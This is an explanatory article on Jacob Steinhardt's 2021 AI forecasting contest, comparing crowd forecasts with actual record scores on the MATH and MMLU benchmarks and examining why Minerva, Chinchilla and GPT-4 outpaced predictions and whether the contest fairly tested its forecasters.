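# Steinhardt's 2021 AI forecasting contest and the underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU

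## The contest and what its forecasters predicted

In August 2021, a crowd of forecasters predicted that by 30 June 2022 the best AI system would solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a test drawn from high school mathematics contests. The best score by that date was 50.3%.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, created the contest with his research group. Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, ran it. Participants predicted the record scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A record score is the highest accuracy that anyone has credibly reported for an eligible system by a given date.

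In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) singled out MATH and MMLU as the most notable of the four benchmarks. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. People who think forecasters are too cautious about AI often cite the results on these two benchmarks. Steinhardt co-authored the papers that introduced both, so in part he was asking outsiders to predict how quickly AI would improve on two hard tests he had helped create.

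### The MATH benchmark

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, with 5,000 of them kept for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is 7 (one pair of yellows and six pairs of two different colours). An AI system has to produce the final answer itself, so guessing rarely succeeds. A program checks the answer against the correct one, allowing only for different ways of writing the same thing.

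For a rough human comparison, six university students each attempted 20 randomly chosen MATH problems in one hour, calculating by hand. A student who does not like mathematics solved 8 (40%). A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%) and missed the other two because of small arithmetic errors. The remaining four students solved 13, 14, 15 and 18. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a score around 50% on MATH is not a beginner's score.

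In early 2021, language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. The highest score came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which Hendrycks and colleagues had first trained on millions of extra mathematics exercises. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% without the extra exercises but with eight solved problems in its prompt.

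Two of their other experiments made the task look even harder. When GPT-2 wrote out a step-by-step solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, which they attributed to early mistakes derailing the rest of the text. When they gave a smaller GPT-2 the whole solution except the final answer, it still got only about 40% right.

From results like these, they concluded that bigger models alone would not bring substantial progress. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy. This estimate can be reconstructed from GPT-2's results. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, a factor of 15, raised its accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or roughly 1.3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, closing the 33-point gap between 6.9% and 40% takes about 26 more tenfold increases, which would bring the model from 1.5 billion to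 about 10³⁵ parameters.

The calculation extends a trend from four small models across 26 powers of ten, so it was never much of a forecast. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" used it to argue that, if existing trends continued, large gains at a practical cost would require "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community". When MATH came out, at least one person told its creators that the dataset was pointless because its problems were too far beyond what AI systems could do. Steinhardt had been somewhat worried about that too.

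### The MMLU benchmark

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions collected from practice exams and other free online sources. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. An easy question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). A hard one describes a man whose blood tests are abnormal after thyroid surgery with moderate bleeding, and asks which of four blood vessels the surgeons must have damaged. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

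Unspecialised workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert performance at 89.8%. The estimate combines 95th-percentile scores from the real exams (about 87% on the US medical licensing exams, for example) with educated guesses where no such figure exists. Nobody sat the whole test to produce it, and no single human expert would come near it across all 57 subjects.

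AI systems started out better on MMLU than on MATH. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance, but the largest reached 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model trained on other question-answering datasets, reached 48.9%. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and it did worst on subjects that need calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues were less pessimistic about scaling up models for MMLU than they would be for MATH a few months later. They said it was unclear whether larger models would solve the test. They worried mainly about a shortage of text, because a model ten times larger needs about five times more data, and people have written far less about specialised subjects than about everyday life.

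### The questions and the rules

The contest had six questions. Two were about computing power: how the largest Chinese machine learning experiment would compare with the largest American one, and how much computing the biggest organisation outside China and the established labs would have used. The other four were about benchmark scores. Besides MATH and MMLU, the group chose Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system still classifies small pictures correctly after an attacker has altered them to fool it. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures robustness more than capability.

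The six questions each had a $5,000 prize pool, for a total of $30,000. Hypermind would pay this out as the yearly results came in, with the payouts rising from $3,000 for the 2022 answers to $12,000 for the 2025 answers. Participants could enter forecasts from August until the end of September 2021. Steinhardt said there were 60 to 70 participants, while *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the DeepMind paper that presented Gopher and measured it against the MMLU forecast, gives 77.

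The two main benchmarks had different rules about which systems counted. On MATH, a system could write out intermediate working before its answer, and its developers could train it in any way that did not use the test problems. The MMLU rule was stricter and excluded any system trained specifically on MMLU data. For both benchmarks, the score had to appear in a published paper or an official announcement from an industry lab, but the developers did not have to release the system to the public. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases on MATH, while those on MMLU would be resolved according to a public leaderboard.

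### How probability forecasts work

Each participant entered a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of a forecaster's belief over all the scores a benchmark might reach, and Hypermind combined these into a crowd forecast. The 12.7% for MATH is the crowd's central estimate, and the spread around it shows how sure the crowd was. Forecasters often describe the spread with a 90% interval, a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value falls below the range and a 5% chance that it falls above.

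Such intervals let readers check a forecaster's confidence as well as their accuracy. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. If they contain it only five times in ten, the forecaster is overconfident, even if the central estimates look sensible. One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster also misses about one time in ten, but a result far outside the interval is stronger evidence than one just past its edge.

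Why would anyone report honest probabilities when money is at stake? That depends on the payment rule. Take a yes-or-no event, and suppose that forecasters lose the square of their error: reporting 70% costs (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who really believes 70% then expects to lose

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

by saying so. Retreating to a cautious 50% raises the expected loss to 0.25. Exaggerating to 90% also raises it to 0.25, because the small saving when the event happens does not make up for the heavy penalty (0.81) when it fails to happen. In general, for a belief *p* and a report *r*, the expected loss works out to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The forecaster can do nothing about the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief.

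A payment rule like this, under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting their true probabilities, is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the loss were the plain error instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%, so the rule would pay people to overstate their confidence. Squared error can also score forecasts of benchmark results. One can treat a distribution over scores as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the record will pass 20% and whether it will pass 30%, and add up the losses.

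In describing the contest, Steinhardt wrote that professional forecasters are typically paid under a proper scoring rule, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. However, Hypermind's entry form limited how wide a distribution could be, which matters for judging the forecasters.

### The 2021 forecasts

The crowd's central estimates for MATH were 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. From the starting point of 6.9%, these are successive gains of about 6, 8, 10 and 21 percentage points, so the crowd expected progress to speed up. Its range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%.

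These forecasts were fairly bold for the time. Under the scaling trend in the MATH paper, no model that anyone could build would reach 40%, but the forecasters expected the record to pass 40% within four years. They must have thought either that the trend would break or that somebody would find better methods.

On MMLU the crowd predicted 57.1% for June 2022. For June 2023 its forecast was 63.4%, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. How much progress that implied depends on where one thinks the record stood in 2021, and accounts of the contest disagree about this. The differences come from which model each account takes as the baseline:

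| Starting point | Model | How it had learned | Implied gain by June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.9% (often rounded to 44%) | GPT-3, largest version | General text only, with up to five solved examples in the prompt | 13.2 points |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA | Extra training on other question-answering datasets | 8.2 points |
| 53.9% | GPT-3, largest version, fine-tuned | Extra training on question-answering examples | 3.2 points |

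A figure of 49.8% also circulated during the contest. No model in the MMLU paper has that score, and it looks like UnifiedQA's 48.9% with two digits swapped.

Of the three models, UnifiedQA is the best that clearly satisfied the contest's rule, since Hendrycks and colleagues tested it without further training. The fine-tuned GPT-3 may not have satisfied it. When they fine-tuned smaller models for the same paper, they included some of MMLU's practice questions in the training data, and a GPT-3 trained that way would have broken the rule. Measured from UnifiedQA's 48.9%, the crowd predicted about eight points of progress in ten months. *Scaling Language Models* and many later retellings use 44% as the baseline, which makes the predicted progress look larger than it was.

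The forecasts for the other two benchmarks in June 2022 were 73.0% on Something Something v2 and 70.4% on adversarial CIFAR-10.

Steinhardt published the results on 18 August 2021 in a blog post, *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, and was struck by how high the MATH forecasts were. He had expected the benchmark to stay hard for AI systems in the near future. He wrote that his own estimate would have been very uncertain, but he was not sure that even the top of his range would have included 50% by 2025. A system that got more than half the problems right would impress him, and one that got 80% right would make him "super-impressed". Yet extrapolating the crowd's trend gave 80% by about 2028. "This still just seems wild to me," he wrote, and he wondered how the forecasters had arrived at their numbers. He nevertheless assumed that they were right and he was wrong, and he came away expecting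 more progress in AI over the next four years than he had before the contest.

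## What happened on the benchmarks, and why

### The June 2022 results

The MATH record on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%, roughly four times the crowd's forecast. The MMLU record on that date was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%. Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals, far into the upper tails of its distributions. The crowd had not expected MATH scores around 50% until 2025, and the MMLU record was already above the forecast for June 2023.

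The crowd did much better on the two vision benchmarks, where both results fell inside its 90% intervals. The record on Something Something v2 was 75.3% (73.0% forecast), and on adversarial CIFAR-10 it was 66.6% (70.4% forecast). This was the only benchmark where progress fell short of the forecast. Steinhardt found the shortfall somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than robustness, though a 3.8-point miss on one benchmark is weak evidence for that.

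Both large forecasting errors concerned language models. Google's Minerva set the MATH record and DeepMind's Chinchilla set the MMLU record, using quite different methods.

### How Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH

Google published Minerva on the day of the deadline. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe how they built it from PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had announced in April 2022. PaLM came in three sizes, and they made a Minerva from each. Their MATH scores make it possible to separate most of the ingredients:

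| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer per problem | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM has 360 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that held the old MATH record of 6.9%, yet it scored only about two points higher. GPT-2 had the advantage of extra training on mathematics exercises. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that bigger models alone would not get far on MATH. But their estimate that 40% accuracy would take 10³⁵ parameters turned out to be irrelevant, because the 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% with about 10²⁴ times fewer.

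The biggest gain came from training on mathematical text. Programs that collect web pages for training often remove formulas along with the formatting code, so a language model may be trained on a page about physics without its equations. Lewkowycz and colleagues kept the formulas. They gathered web pages that used a common format for displaying mathematics and added 1.2 million scientific papers from the preprint server arXiv, for a total of 38.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then continued PaLM's training on this collection, mixed with a little general text.

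This raised the largest model's score by 24.8 points, from 8.8% to 33.6%. Even the smallest Minerva scored 14.1%, above both the largest PaLM and the crowd's forecast. The largest model might have improved further with more training, since it trained on only 26 billion tokens, less than one pass through the collection, while the smallest trained on 164 billion.

By contrast, further training on MATH's own training problems did not help the smallest Minerva model, whose score slipped to about 13%. The same training raised the smallest PaLM model's score from 1.5% to 5.6%. Minerva seems to have already learned from its broader training data what a model could learn from those problems in this way.

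Minerva writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. Its prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, and the model continued in the same style. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report how much this improved its score on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, Steinhardt put the gain for PaLM at around 40 points.

Writing out the steps had lowered GPT-2's score, but it helped here, probably because this model made fewer mistakes per step. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes correctly with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Working through the steps therefore beats guessing the answer directly only when a model is reliable enough at each step.

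The errors of the smaller Minerva models fit this picture. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at 216 problems on which the 8-billion and 62-billion versions each strongly favoured one answer and exactly one of them was right. The larger model was right on 201 of these. The smaller model's most common errors on those 201 were incorrect reasoning (82 cases) and incorrect calculation (70), with only 22 cases of misunderstanding the question.

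**Majority voting.** A language model can pick each word partly at random, so it can produce different solutions to the same problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues had the largest Minerva solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. This raised its score further, from 33.6% to 50.3%.

Voting works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. For example, the answer to the marble problem from MATH is 7. If a model tries it ten times and answers 7 four times and 6, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 18 once each, a randomly chosen answer is right only 40% of the time, but 7 easily wins the vote. If a model answers correctly in 30% of its attempts and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, then in 64 attempts it will give the right answer about 19 times and each wrong one at most about 6 times, so the right answer will almost always win.

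Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model makes the same mistake in 40% of its attempts and is right in 30%, the mistake will usually get the most votes, and the chance of a correct final answer drops below 20%. More votes do not fix this, since they only identify the model's most common answer more reliably. On MATH, 64 attempts gave about 97% of the accuracy that a much larger number would give.

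Of the rise from the old record of 6.9% to 50.3%, 1.9 points came from moving to PaLM with written-out reasoning, 24.8 from training on mathematical text, and 16.7 from voting. This split depends on the order in which one adds the changes. Model size seems to matter little when it is added first, but among the finished Minerva models with voting, going from 8 to 540 billion parameters doubled the score. Even without special mathematical training or voting, OpenAI's general-purpose davinci-002 beat the forecast, scoring 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it for comparison.

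### Did Minerva really solve the problems?

MATH grades only the final answer, so a model can get credit for an answer it reached by faulty reasoning. To see how often this happened, Lewkowycz and colleagues read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems. They estimated that about 8% of its correct answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest of the five levels. Excluding those answers would lower the score by a few points, but it would still be far above the forecast.

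Memorisation would be a more serious problem. Many competition problems are on the web with their solutions, and a model that had seen them could simply repeat the answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for this in three ways, using the 62-billion-parameter model:

- They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which the model's votes agreed most, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained the problems.
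- They rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers. The model did about as well on the new versions as on the originals.
- They compared the model's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of its 256 attempts was nearly identical to the official solution, usually a short one. When they threw out the attempts that most resembled official solutions, accuracy under voting held up.

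The rewritten problems are the best evidence, because a memorised answer is useless once the numbers change, but there were only 20 of them. The search covered only the web pages that Google had added for Minerva, not the general text that PaLM had been trained on before. Memorisation may therefore have helped on some problems, but it probably doesn't explain most of the jump from 8.8% to 50.3%, particularly since PaLM had already been trained on that text when it scored 8.8%.

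### How Chinchilla raised the MMLU record

Models passed the crowd's June 2022 forecast for MMLU within about ten weeks of the contest closing to new predictions. In December 2021, DeepMind announced Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that scored 60.0%. Chinchilla followed in March 2022 and scored 67.5%, although it was a quarter of Gopher's size and took about the same amount of computing to train.

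Training a language model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. On a fixed computing budget, a developer who wants a larger model must train it on less text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that a developer with ten times the computing budget make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 and Gopher differed a good deal in size, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

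DeepMind tested the advice by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* concludes that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. The OpenAI experiments had used the same training schedule for every model, regardless of the amount of text, which biased the comparison towards large models.

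By the new rule, Gopher was about four times too big for its computing budget. DeepMind therefore trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse in four. The comparison is unusually clean because DeepMind built both models with a similar design and much the same sources of text, though it also changed a few technical details of the training.

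None of this work targeted MMLU. Chinchilla was a better language model in general, so its scores rose on MMLU and on most other tests. The 20-to-1 ratio became a common rule of thumb, but it gives the best model for a given training budget without accounting for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio implies, because small models are cheaper to run.

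A score higher than the record of 67.5% was possible in June 2022. On MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, which make up about a third of the test, Minerva scored 75.0% with voting, while Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Steinhardt calculated that a system that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would have scored about 74%. No such system existed because different laboratories had built the two models.

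### From 2023 to the end of the contest

The next big rise on both benchmarks came with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023 with five solved examples in its prompt. That was 23 points above the crowd's forecast for June 2023 and close to the 89.8% that "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" had estimated for experts. OpenAI published too little about GPT-4's size and training data for outsiders to work out where the gain came from.

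In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached 69.6% on MATH with a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on mathematics. They also found a way to choose among the model's answers that added roughly ten points over majority voting, but this higher score did not count for the contest because the method relied on training data that the rules excluded.

Steinhardt roughly guessed that about 8 points of the rise since Minerva came from training GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions that had led to correct answers. He attributed another 5 points to GPT-4's larger size, 4 to a Chinchilla-style balance between model size and training text, and 2 to more text overall. He subtracted 1 point because GPT-4 had less specifically mathematical training than Minerva.

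The table compares the 2021 forecasts with the records, for all four years on MATH and for the first two on MMLU.

| Benchmark | Date | 2021 forecast | Record score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% (Minerva) |
| MATH | 30 June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% (fine-tuned GPT-4) |
| MATH | 30 June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
| MATH | 30 June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |
| MMLU | 30 June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% (Chinchilla) |
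| MMLU | 30 June 2023 | 63.4% | 86.4% (GPT-4) |

The MATH figures for 2024 and 2025 are minimums because a record cannot fall. The 94.8% is the result of a question on Metaculus, a public site that combines its users' predictions into a crowd forecast. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked users how high the score would go before 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Metaculus ran the question separately from the contest, so the contest's rules might give a slightly different number. That difference could hardly make the contest forecast correct, since its range for June 2025 ended at about 60%.

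Letting a model write and run computer code makes a large difference to MATH scores. In August 2023, researchers reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with code, compared with a record of 69.6% two months earlier. The creators of MATH do not count such results. The competitions behind many of the problems ban calculators, and a short program can solve some of the hardest problems by trying every possible answer, which takes little mathematical insight.

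Like the 2021 crowd, forecasters in a large 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress on both benchmarks, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

In 2026, the strongest AI systems score too close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. A score of 94.8% on MATH means missing about one problem in twenty, and some questions in both benchmarks are faulty, with a wrong official answer or wording that allows more than one answer. If 3% of the official answers were wrong, for example, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 97%, and scoring higher would require reproducing some of the errors.

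## Was the contest a fair test of its forecasters?

One explanation for the 2022 miss is that the contest was a poor test of forecasting skill. Hypermind limited how uncertain a forecast could be, offered only a few dollars per answer and let anyone enter. The MATH record also came out on the last day that counted. If these problems caused the error, it is weak evidence about how well good forecasters can predict AI.

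In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, written after the first results, Steinhardt (2022) called several of these concerns plausible but argued that the progress was surprising anyway. His best evidence was that skilled forecasters had also expected much less progress, including a group that he had paid well and that did not use Hypermind's entry form. This suggests that a better contest would have produced a similar error.

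### The limit on the width of forecasts

Hypermind's form capped the standard deviation of each forecast, which limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained in 2021, long before the results, that the limits seemed arbitrary, varied across questions and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. He asked his readers to look mostly at his medians. Steinhardt also warned in 2021 that the cap might have artificially narrowed the crowd's range for MATH in 2025.

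This objection is serious because the main sign of overconfidence in 2022 was that two results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the form kept participants from entering the intervals they believed in, the misses were partly due to the form.

A rough calculation shows how much the cap could explain on MATH. Assume that the crowd's forecast for June 2022 was a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a median of 12.7% and a 95th percentile of 20%, so that it gave a 5% chance to any score above 20%. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported in 2023 that the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, so this assumption is, if anything, generous to them. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its median, which makes the standard deviation

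(20 − 12.7) / 1.645 ≈ 4.4 points.

The actual MATH result, 50.3%, was 37.6 points above the median forecast, or about 8.5 standard deviations. Even if the cap had made the curve three times too narrow, the result would still have been 2.8 standard deviations above the median, and the crowd would have given a score that high about a 1 in 400 chance. For 50.3% to fall at the 95th percentile, the standard deviation would have to be about 23 points. On MMLU, where the result was only 10.4 points above the median, a standard deviation of about 6 points would be enough.

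But a bell curve is a poor shape for a MATH forecast. A record cannot fall, so the result could be at most about 6 points below the crowd's median but far above it. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 23 points would put 29% of its probability on scores below zero. A better forecast would have a hump near the current score and a long tail above it, in case somebody finds a much better method. For example, a forecaster could put 90% of the probability on the narrow curve and spread the other 10% evenly over scores from 10% to 90%. The median would rise by less than a point, but the chance of a score above 50.3% would rise from almost zero to 5%.

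Metaculus lets users combine several curves into one forecast. After the results, Lifland said he would probably have given more weight to high MATH scores if Hypermind had allowed this. But he had not used the full width that Hypermind's form allowed on MATH, and he thought it about 90% likely that the actual score of 50.3% would still have exceeded his 95th percentile.

The cap on standard deviation did limit his MMLU forecast. In his 2021 notes he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result without the cap, and said the same might be true of the crowd's. These are guesses about what he would have entered, made after he knew the result. They are hardly self-serving, though, since he also called his MATH prediction "quite poor".

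The cap cannot explain why both large errors were in the same direction. Another participant suggested that uninformed forecasters may have guessed close to the current record because Hypermind plotted it next to the question. This might explain the direction of the errors, but nobody has tested it, and the crowd's median for MATH was still almost twice the record at the time.

### The pay

Steinhardt calculated that the $5,000 for each benchmark, divided among 60 to 70 participants, came to about $80 per person, or $20 for each of the four years. This overstates the reward for the 2022 forecasts, which accounted for only $3,000 of the $30,000. If the six questions shared that money equally, then with 65 participants the average payment for the 2022 MATH forecast was

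$3,000 / (6 × 65) ≈ $7.70.

The average payout may have been even lower. Lifland later reported finishing 70th out of 146 forecasters in the 2022 ranking, and with that many people the average would be about $3.40. Accurate forecasters could earn more than the average, but few people would spend a day reading about language models for these sums.

Other forecasting platforms share this problem. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, observed that even well-funded platforms pay their forecasters badly, so forecasting remains a hobby and people research each question only briefly. He added that scoring rules often discourage forecasters from sharing what they know. In this contest the prize pool was fixed, so anyone who shared a good argument with other participants reduced their own expected winnings. Lifland found very little discussion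 on the question pages, although he posted links to his own reasoning there.

Low pay should have hurt the forecasts on every benchmark, yet the crowd's 90% intervals contained both vision results. A quick look at past scores may have been enough for those two questions, while MATH, which was only a few months old, may have needed more research. Forecasts made for higher pay are a better test of whether money mattered.

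Steinhardt gave about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that included Lifland and Sempere, for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026. That was five times the roughly $500 that all Hypermind participants together could earn from the 2022 MATH question. He chose the group for its good track record and its particular interest in AI. Its members also used a different tool, Elicit, which didn't limit the shape of their forecast.

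Their forecast was still too low. They saw only about a 25% chance that the record would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

Steinhardt inferred that 50.3% must have been much further into the tail of whatever Samotsvety expected for 2022. He is probably right, but their forecast for 2026 does not quite prove it. It implies only that their chance of the record passing 50.3% in 2022 was no higher than about 25%, because a record that passes 50.3% in 2022 has also passed it by 2026. Spread evenly over four or five years, 25% comes to 5% or 6% a year, which would put 50.3% near the upper edge of a 90% interval for 2022. Forecasters who expect gradual progress would give the first year less than that. Later results are stronger evidence that Samotsvety underestimated progress, since they had put about three quarters of their probability for 2026 below 50.3% and the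 record was at least 94.8% by January 2025.

### Who the forecasters were

Later accounts often call the Hypermind participants superforecasters, meaning generalists with a strong measured track record. Planned Obsolescence does so throughout, and Steinhardt used the word once in 2023. The label is inaccurate because, as far as Lifland could tell, anyone could enter. Some participants may have had excellent records, but nobody had selected them on that basis. Good Judgment, the company that recruits and certifies superforecasters, was not involved. Steinhardt later guessed that he would have gone to Good Judgment if the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had not funded the contest.

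Lifland's forecasts suggest that more skilled forecasters would not have come closer. He and his Samotsvety team had led the rankings on INFER, another forecasting platform, and in 2021 he thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that anyone could join. But his forecasts for MATH and MMLU were lower than the crowd's and further from the actual results. He is only one person, and because he belonged to Samotsvety, his forecasts and the group's may not be independent evidence.

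Lifland later thought he had made two mistakes on both benchmarks. He had underestimated how many easy improvements remained now that GPT-3 had drawn so much interest to language models, and he had given too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. On SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning tasks, AI systems passed the human score within about a year and a half.

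Owain Evans, an AI researcher, made a similar point in a comment on *AI Forecasting One Year In*. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Researchers had also tried very few models and methods on MATH by the time of the contest, so its low scores were weak evidence of what was possible. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying this with hindsight.

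If Lifland and Evans are right, there was evidence in 2021 for forecasts with a much longer upper tail. Better pay might have led more participants to look for it, but Samotsvety was better paid and its forecasts were still too low.

Steinhardt's opinion of the Hypermind crowd has fallen over time. In 2022 he argued that they did not lack any obvious AI-specific skill, since their forecasts had been closer than his own. But in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post that criticises Open Philanthropy's views on AI, he wrote that they "seemed not super good at AI questions", or else had not tried hard enough. He added that, as a check, he had also worked with some very good, AI-focused forecasters (presumably Samotsvety), and that their advance predictions showed they were surprised too.

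### The deadline

Minerva came out on the day of the deadline, which Steinhardt had heard was pure coincidence. If Google had waited one more day, the official MATH record would have stayed near 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked a little too optimistic. OpenAI's davinci-002 could score 19.1%, but that figure also comes from the Minerva paper. Record scores can lag behind what existing systems can do because they depend on what researchers have tested and published.

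So the forecasters were unlucky only in their 2022 forecast. The 50.3% result was already far above their forecasts for 2023 and 2024, and it nearly matched their forecast for 2025. If it had come out a day later, the 2022 forecast would have been a near miss, but the 2023 forecast would have been just as wrong, since the record had reached 69.6% by the 2023 deadline.

The timing made no difference on MMLU. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, dates Chinchilla's score of 67.5% to 29 March 2022, three months before the deadline.

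### Would machine learning researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt claimed in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher would probably have been even further off than the crowd, though he acknowledged that he had no advance predictions to check this against. He reasoned that he had expected slower progress than the crowd, and that most researchers expected slower progress than he did. He described himself as "somewhat more aggressive" than the median researcher, while some of his students said "much more aggressive". He also cited the person who had called MATH pointless.

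This is thin evidence. Steinhardt did not publish a probability distribution of his own in 2021. The crowd's 52% forecast for 2025 astonished him most, but that does not strictly imply that his median for June 2022 was below 12.7%. His view of his colleagues came from informal conversations, where people have no reason to think carefully about a number. The blog Planned Obsolescence reported finding no similar advance predictions from other machine learning researchers. It quotes the pessimistic passage in the MATH paper, but Steinhardt co-wrote that paper, so the passage adds little to what he said about himself.

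Researchers did fairly well when they made formal forecasts from mid-2022 onwards, and Steinhardt then became more optimistic about expert predictions. But most of those forecasts came after Minerva, so they cannot show what the same people would have predicted a year earlier.

The median researcher may also be the wrong comparison, because a few people at the leading laboratories know unpublished results. One Hypermind forecaster recused themselves from a later MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score months before the public did. Steinhardt's claim is plausible for researchers without such access, but it is too uncertain to show that the Hypermind crowd was good at AI questions.

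### What survives on each benchmark

The cap may have distorted the crowd's 90% intervals on MATH, but the forecasts can be judged by their medians, which were too low by 37.6 points in 2022 and 48.6 points in 2023. Samotsvety's forecast, made without the cap or the poor pay, was also far too low. Better conditions might have produced a longer upper tail and a less embarrassing miss, but there is little reason to think they would have brought the 2022 median anywhere near 50%.

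The MMLU result is more ambiguous. The crowd's median was about 10 points too low, but a modestly wider forecast would have covered the result, and the cap may be why the crowd did not enter one. The MMLU miss also makes the contest as a whole look worse. Calibrated forecasters making four independent forecasts have only about a 5% chance of two or more results outside their 90% intervals, but a 34% chance of at least one. If the MMLU result had fallen inside its interval, the number of misses in 2022 would have been unremarkable, and only the size of the MATH error would have stood out.

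The cap is a weaker excuse for the crowd's MMLU forecast for June 2023. A normal distribution centered on the crowd's median would need a standard deviation of about 14 points to put GPT-4's 86.4% at the 95th percentile.

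## Do forecasters generally underestimate AI progress?

Some people take the contest, in which one crowd underestimated progress on two tests, as evidence that forecasters systematically underestimate AI. They argue that the same error affects forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If so, transformative AI will probably arrive sooner than those forecasts suggest.

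The 2021 forecasts for MATH were far too low. The argument that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress also requires this error to be systematic and to carry over from forecasts of benchmark scores to forecasts of dates that may be decades away.

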